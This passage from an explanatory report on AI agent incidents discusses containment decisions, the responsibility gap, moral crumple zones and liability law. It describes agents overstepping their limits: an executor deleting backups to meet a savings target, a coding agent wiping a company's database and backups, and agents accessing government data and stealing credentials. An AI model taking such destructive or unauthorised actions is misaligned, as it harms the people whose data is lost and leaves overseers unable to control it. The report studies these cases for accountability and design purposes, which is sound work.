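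The scenarios are hypothetical, and the Institute leaves detailed procedures to later documents. A more fundamental problem is that a small intervention needs a correct diagnosis. If the Incident Judge wrongly blamed the executor and blocked its delete command, the nightly storage rule would keep deleting backups. Investigators have needed weeks to explain some of the 2026 incidents, so expecting an AI to do so reliably within seconds seems optimistic. When the cause is unclear, it is probably better to pause more components than necessary and then release them one at a time.

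### Deciding beforehand who may stop what

A wide pause can itself cause damage. Saul says that customers who improvise containment during an incident sometimes do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent can corrupt data that other systems rely on, and reverting to an earlier model can break services that depend on the current one.

Containment can still disrupt operations when it is automated. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in which researchers trained a defence agent on a replica of an industrial network. The agent counts the data packets moving through the network and decides when to reset a machine, which can briefly interrupt the plant. The best version performed nearly as well as a baseline agent that could see the full state of the network, but it had a model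 of how the attacker behaves. Nobody could supply a comparable model for an agent that invents its own way to reach a target. The researchers left operational safety to future work.

The security company Check Point would shut an agent down completely only as a last resort. ETN's Finnish-language article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports the company's view that an agent under an attacker's control needs an immediate automatic stop, while an overeager agent usually needs only redirection. Check Point considers the overeager agent much more common. It proposes a system that would check each planned action against the original task, block dangerous actions and offer safe alternatives. If an agent tried to delete a backup, the system could refuse and suggest cheaper storage. Check Point also warns that users will find ways around a safeguard that interrupts their work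 too readily.

In laboratory tests by the security company that proposed it, offering an agent an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as with no protection. The reported result covers only attacks, not overeager agents. The proposal treats the two cases differently, but a team often cannot tell at first which one it faces. If the system refuses the deletion, the backups are safe in either case, and once the team knows more, it can decide whether to stop the agent completely.

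Whether to automate a stop depends on how often the alarm is right and what each mistake costs. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss that a timely stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping for no reason. An automatic stop is worthwhile on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose only 0.4% of alarms are real, as in the earlier calculation for a single monitor, and a stop prevents a loss of $100,000. Stopping automatically then saves money on average if a false alarm costs less than about $400. Delaying one deletion until the next morning costs almost nothing, but halting customers' uploads could cost far more.

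Saul recommends settling these questions for each component before an incident, with engineers and business managers in the room. They list the options, work out what each would cost the business, and name the person with authority to accept that cost. For the storage agents, the result might look like this:

| Action | Who may order it | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a deletion | The storage system, automatically | A file takes up space for another day |
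| Pause the three agents | The cut-off, automatically, or any employee on duty | The clean-up finishes late |
| Cancel the executor's credentials | The engineer on call | Someone has to repair half-finished jobs |
| Disable an account that other programs share | The head of operations or a named deputy | Customers cannot upload files |

The third row can be more serious than it looks. Suppose the executor saves space by compressing backups, and deletes each original before it has finished writing the compressed version. Stopping it between the deletion and the end of the write would destroy the backup. In STPA's terms, this is an action that ends too soon, so the team should analyse the stop command like any other. If the company makes the executor keep each original until it has tested the compressed copy, a person or a program can stop it at any time without losing data.

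## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm?

If the company cannot restore its backups, someone has to bear the loss. Responsibility for it involves three separate questions, which people tend to argue about as if they were one: what caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, and who must pay for it or repair it. If a burglar destroys the files, the burglar caused the harm, deserves the blame and must pay. If an executor deletes them to save money, it is clearly part of the cause, but it cannot pay and there is little point in blaming it. The trainee who passed the savings target to the planner also contributed to the harm, though hardly anyone would blame her. An insurer may have to pay for the whole loss even though it did nothing to cause it.

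### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the things that learning machines do. On his account, people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and is therefore responsible for the results as long as it works as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. In his example, someone who burns down the house while using a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

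No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building chose to cause it. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and must therefore face a responsibility gap. He notes that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society usually shares the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance.

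The deleted backups fit this account fairly well. The executor ran without errors, and the company couldn't have learned from any manual that it would treat backups as waste. But Matthias's clearest cases are machines that keep learning while they work, whereas a rented model usually stays the same until its developer updates it. The company can therefore run the same model on dummy files hundreds of times before trusting it with real ones. The company still can't predict a particular run, but it can learn far more than the lift's manufacturer could.

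Another difficulty is that several people had some control, which is known as the problem of many hands. One employee wrote the savings target, another set the executor's permissions and a third designed the verifier's test, while people at other companies built the model and the software around it. Each can truthfully say that the backups would have survived if somebody else had acted differently. They may share plenty of blame without there being an obvious way to divide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to work out afterwards who was responsible.

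Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined accidents in automated systems and found that the blame tended to go to the human operators, even when they had little control. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology, because the human operator takes the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks because they did not want to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects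 that the focus on them drew attention away from designers, managers and regulators. The person blamed can face serious consequences. When Elish wrote, the safety driver of a self-driving Uber that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona faced possible manslaughter charges.

### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

An obvious reply to Matthias is that nobody has to run an unpredictable machine. Although the company did not choose the deletion, it had full control over the decision to let an agent delete files when it could not predict which ones. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for a bite even if they didn't want it to happen or know when it would.

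Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. That defence is reasonable for another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, because patients would also suffer if nobody used it. It is much weaker for a storage clean-up, since the company could have moved old files to cheaper storage or paid the bill.

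Matthias also rejects an appeal to statistics. He argues that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible for one. This seems right about blame for a particular error, but not about the decision to run the machine. Suppose trials show that the executor destroys something important in one clean-up out of 200. If the company schedules 400 clean-ups, the chance of at least one such loss is about 87% (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰). A loss is therefore foreseeable, even though the company can't know which clean-up will cause it.

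This reply covers only the kinds of harm that the company knew about or should have known about, and what it should have known depends on when it deployed the agents. DLA Piper was already telling companies in August 2025 that agents could take harmful actions and that whoever deployed them might be liable, so an operator surprised in late 2026 has less of an excuse than one surprised in 2024. The reply is also more useful for deciding who should pay than who deserves blame. A company that tested the executor, kept separate copies and still lost a customer's files through bad luck might owe the customer money without having done anything blameworthy.

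### The deleted backups, party by party

When an AI agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, the software company using it, people quickly looked for a single culprit. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them in nine seconds on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Some of PocketOS's customers, which are car rental firms, could not find the records of people arriving to collect a car. The founder, Jer Crane, said he had contacted lawyers. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Crane held the tool and the model responsible, while commentators online said it was entirely his own fault.

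The storage company has a similar set of parties. Suppose that one employee set the 20% target and another countersigned the verifier's report after the deletion:

| Party | What it could foresee | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That the model might reach a target by destructive means, but nothing about this company's files | Training, tests before release, warnings to customers |
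| Harness supplier | That customers would connect the agent to live storage and keep the default settings | The defaults, a confirmation step before bulk deletions, the quality of the logs |
| Operator | That the executor could delete the backups, and that losing them would be serious | Permissions, separate copies, the verifier's test, whether to use agents at all |
| Employee who set the goal | That a 20% cut might affect useful files, but perhaps not that the executor could reach the backups | The wording of the task |
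| Reviewer | Very little, from a report that showed only a lower bill | Whether to ask for a trial restore, which could reveal the loss but not prevent it |

On these facts, the operator bears the largest share of responsibility, because it knew what mattered and had the means to protect it. The operator here is the organisation, including the managers who decided how much time and money to spend on safeguards. The reviewer had the least control of anyone but is the most likely to be blamed, because she signed the report, while nobody signed the decision to leave restores out of it.

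The developer's share of the responsibility depends on facts that the company may not have. If the developer's own tests had shown the model destroying data to reach targets, and the developer had told nobody, its share would be much larger. If it had warned customers clearly and the company had ignored the warning, its share would be smaller. A harness supplier's share would also be larger if it had advertised a confirmation step that didn't work.

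Bernard Montel of Tenable proposes a similar division in TechRadar. He holds the developer responsible for baseline safety and for how well the model follows instructions, and the business responsible for the permissions and environment it provides. He says a business that gives an agent full write access to a live database is liable for the damage, but liability shifts to the vendor if the vendor promised a specific limit and a defect in the model broke it. The rule is workable, but it doesn't settle how to divide the loss when a business grants such access and a defect also breaks a promised limit.

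Montel also says that accountability "always lands on the human administrators who configured its permissions". That may well be what happens, but Elish's work gives good reason not to make it a principle. For example, an administrator may have granted broad access because a manager wanted the agents running by Friday.

### Intent, care and defects in the law

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. But the law has long made people pay for harm they did not intend, and sometimes for harm that was not their fault.

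| Branch of law | What someone has to prove | The deleted backups |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-misuse offences | Usually that a person acted with intent or knowledge | Very unlikely to be an offence, because the executor had permission |
| Negligence | That a lack of reasonable care caused foreseeable harm | Customers might sue the company, and the company might sue its suppliers |
| Product liability | That a defect in a product caused damage of a kind the law covers | In the EU, no claim for the company, but possibly one for private customers |

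Intent is the main obstacle to a criminal case. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. No person told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the agents cannot commit the offence themselves because they are not legal persons. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes the same obstacle in Maltese law, and distinguishes people who act in good faith from those who use AI to do harm on purpose. Some offences cover recklessness, however, and a laboratory that, after repeated incidents, keeps running agents in an environment it knows to be insecure would find it harder to plead good faith.

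Negligence requires no intent. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) sets out the state's general rule, under which people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person was careless too. One way to decide whether a precaution was part of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose. If B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent when

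B < P × L.

Suppose a second set of backups would cost $2,000 a year, the first set has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, and losing it would cost $100,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so the company should have paid for the second set. This holds even if nobody predicted the executor's reasoning. The probability of loss is the weak point in the calculation, because few companies have run agents for long enough to estimate it.

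Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts points out that this rule, passed as AB 316, is narrow. It doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and a defendant can still present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more at fault. A defendant in California can therefore still make something like Matthias's argument, as long as it rests on what people could have foreseen and not on the machine's independence.

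### The EU's new rules on defective software

Under product liability, unlike negligence, a claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends product liability to software. That includes software supplied as a cloud service, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

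A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to go on learning, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. Four rules matter particularly for agents:

- *Proof.* If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. It must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.
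- *Other people's acts.* A third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a defective agent deleted files because an outsider had planted an instruction, the manufacturer could not use the outsider to lower the bill.
- *Components.* The maker of a defective component, such as a model, can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the product around it. Model developers and harness suppliers will have a strong incentive to blame each other.
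- *Undiscoverable defects.* A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

The last rule, a defence that countries can choose to exclude, comes closest to recognising a responsibility gap. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it. Each published incident also makes the defence harder to use for later incidents.

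The company cannot use the European Union's rules to recover its own loss, because only natural persons can claim and lost data is covered only if it is not used for professional purposes. The company would have to rely on negligence or its contracts. A customer who lost family photos might have a claim, possibly against the company if its storage service counts as a product.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from the original 9 December. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so the directive won't settle the disputes from the summer of 2026. Member states had until 9 December to change their national laws. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps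 and five with no known public progress. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline.

The EU had planned a separate law on liability for AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products, and the law has not changed yet.

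### Who took responsibility after the 2026 incidents

Developers and their testing partners have mostly argued about causes, as when Meta blamed Irregular and Irregular's chief executive pointed to the models. An outside company whose credentials an agent has stolen cares little about who left a test connected to the internet. Where several firms are liable for the same damage, the EU directive lets the injured person claim the full amount from any of them, and the firms can then divide the cost among themselves. But the directive doesn't protect companies, so most of the victims in 2026 could not have used it even if it had applied.

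The clearest acceptance of responsibility came at the Australian inquiry, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. These included the Medicare portal, from which an agent took non-public statistics on 18 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI found out in August and notified the government on 10 September, by email to a publicly available address. OpenAI therefore notified the government 84 days after the Medicare incident and between 10 and 40 days after finding out.

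Kwon called the breaches accidental, but admitted that OpenAI should have warned the people affected much sooner. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and had learnt that it was better to share partial information. Whatever anyone thinks about the agent's actions in June, there is no responsibility gap for the delay, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach and decided to wait.

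Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, but following it means potential victims pay for protection against a risk that OpenAI's own tests had helped to create. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for further cases.

The Australian government has set up a task force and is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law and whether to make companies report such incidents. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. The government's handling of the breach has also attracted attention. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

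ExecutiveGov reports that US Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, which could be an advantage because people may speak more openly to investigators who want to find the cause and cannot punish them. Air-accident investigation works on a similar principle.

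No court appears to have ruled on any of these incidents yet, so it is uncertain how judges would divide responsibility among a developer, a testing partner and an operator.

### What to settle before an incident

A company can settle some of these arguments beforehand by adding names and duties to its threat model. Matheson advises makers of medical products to establish, for each digital element that affects safety, who can change it, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act on a problem. The storage company could do the same for the executor:

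| Item | Entry in the threat model | Argument it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of storage approves the executor's tasks and permissions | Whether an administrator granted the access without permission |
| Authority to stop it | Any employee on duty may pause it, with no penalty for a false alarm | Whether the reviewer should have stopped something she had no power to stop |
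| Duty to notify | Suppliers report within three days if they find that the model destroys data to reach a target | Whether the developer knew of the problem and should have said so |
| Evidence | Each supplier keeps agreed logs for a year and provides them on request | Whether the model, the harness or the settings led to the deletion |
| Accepted risk | The operations director agreed to run the agents without trial restores, with reasons and a date | Whether anyone senior knew that the verifier checked only the bill |

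Naming an owner for an agent helps only if that person can refuse to run it. Otherwise, the company has only chosen in advance who will take the blame if the agent causes harm.

Contracts have to set out suppliers' duties. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to preserve evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. The National Law Review also recommends reviewing indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. A small company is unlikely to get a large developer to change its standard terms, so it may have to choose a different supplier or buy insurance. Montel expects insurers to have a strong influence, because if they refused to cover agents without limits and monitoring, developers would have to build these in.

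Written records can also count against the company. An entry showing that the operations director accepted the risk would be useful evidence for a customer who sued. The National Law Review suggests having lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the reports can stay confidential in court. This could conflict with the US agencies' request that organisations share timelines and lessons.

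Although the agencies' practices of October 2026 are voluntary and expressly not legal guidance, the National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for reasonable design and deployment. In a negligence case, a court has to decide what a careful company would have done, and a new technology has little established custom. The claimant can point to a list from three government agencies, which makes it harder for the defendant to say that nobody had thought of the precaution. The practices could also become binding by agreement, if customers write them into contracts or insurers make them a condition of cover.

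A court is unlikely to hold a storage company to every practice on a list written mainly for laboratories, but it could reasonably expect the company to limit what the executor can delete, which was standard advice long before October 2026. Following the whole list would not prove that the company had been careful. A company with excellent logs and a working stop button could still be negligent if it had never tried to restore a backup.
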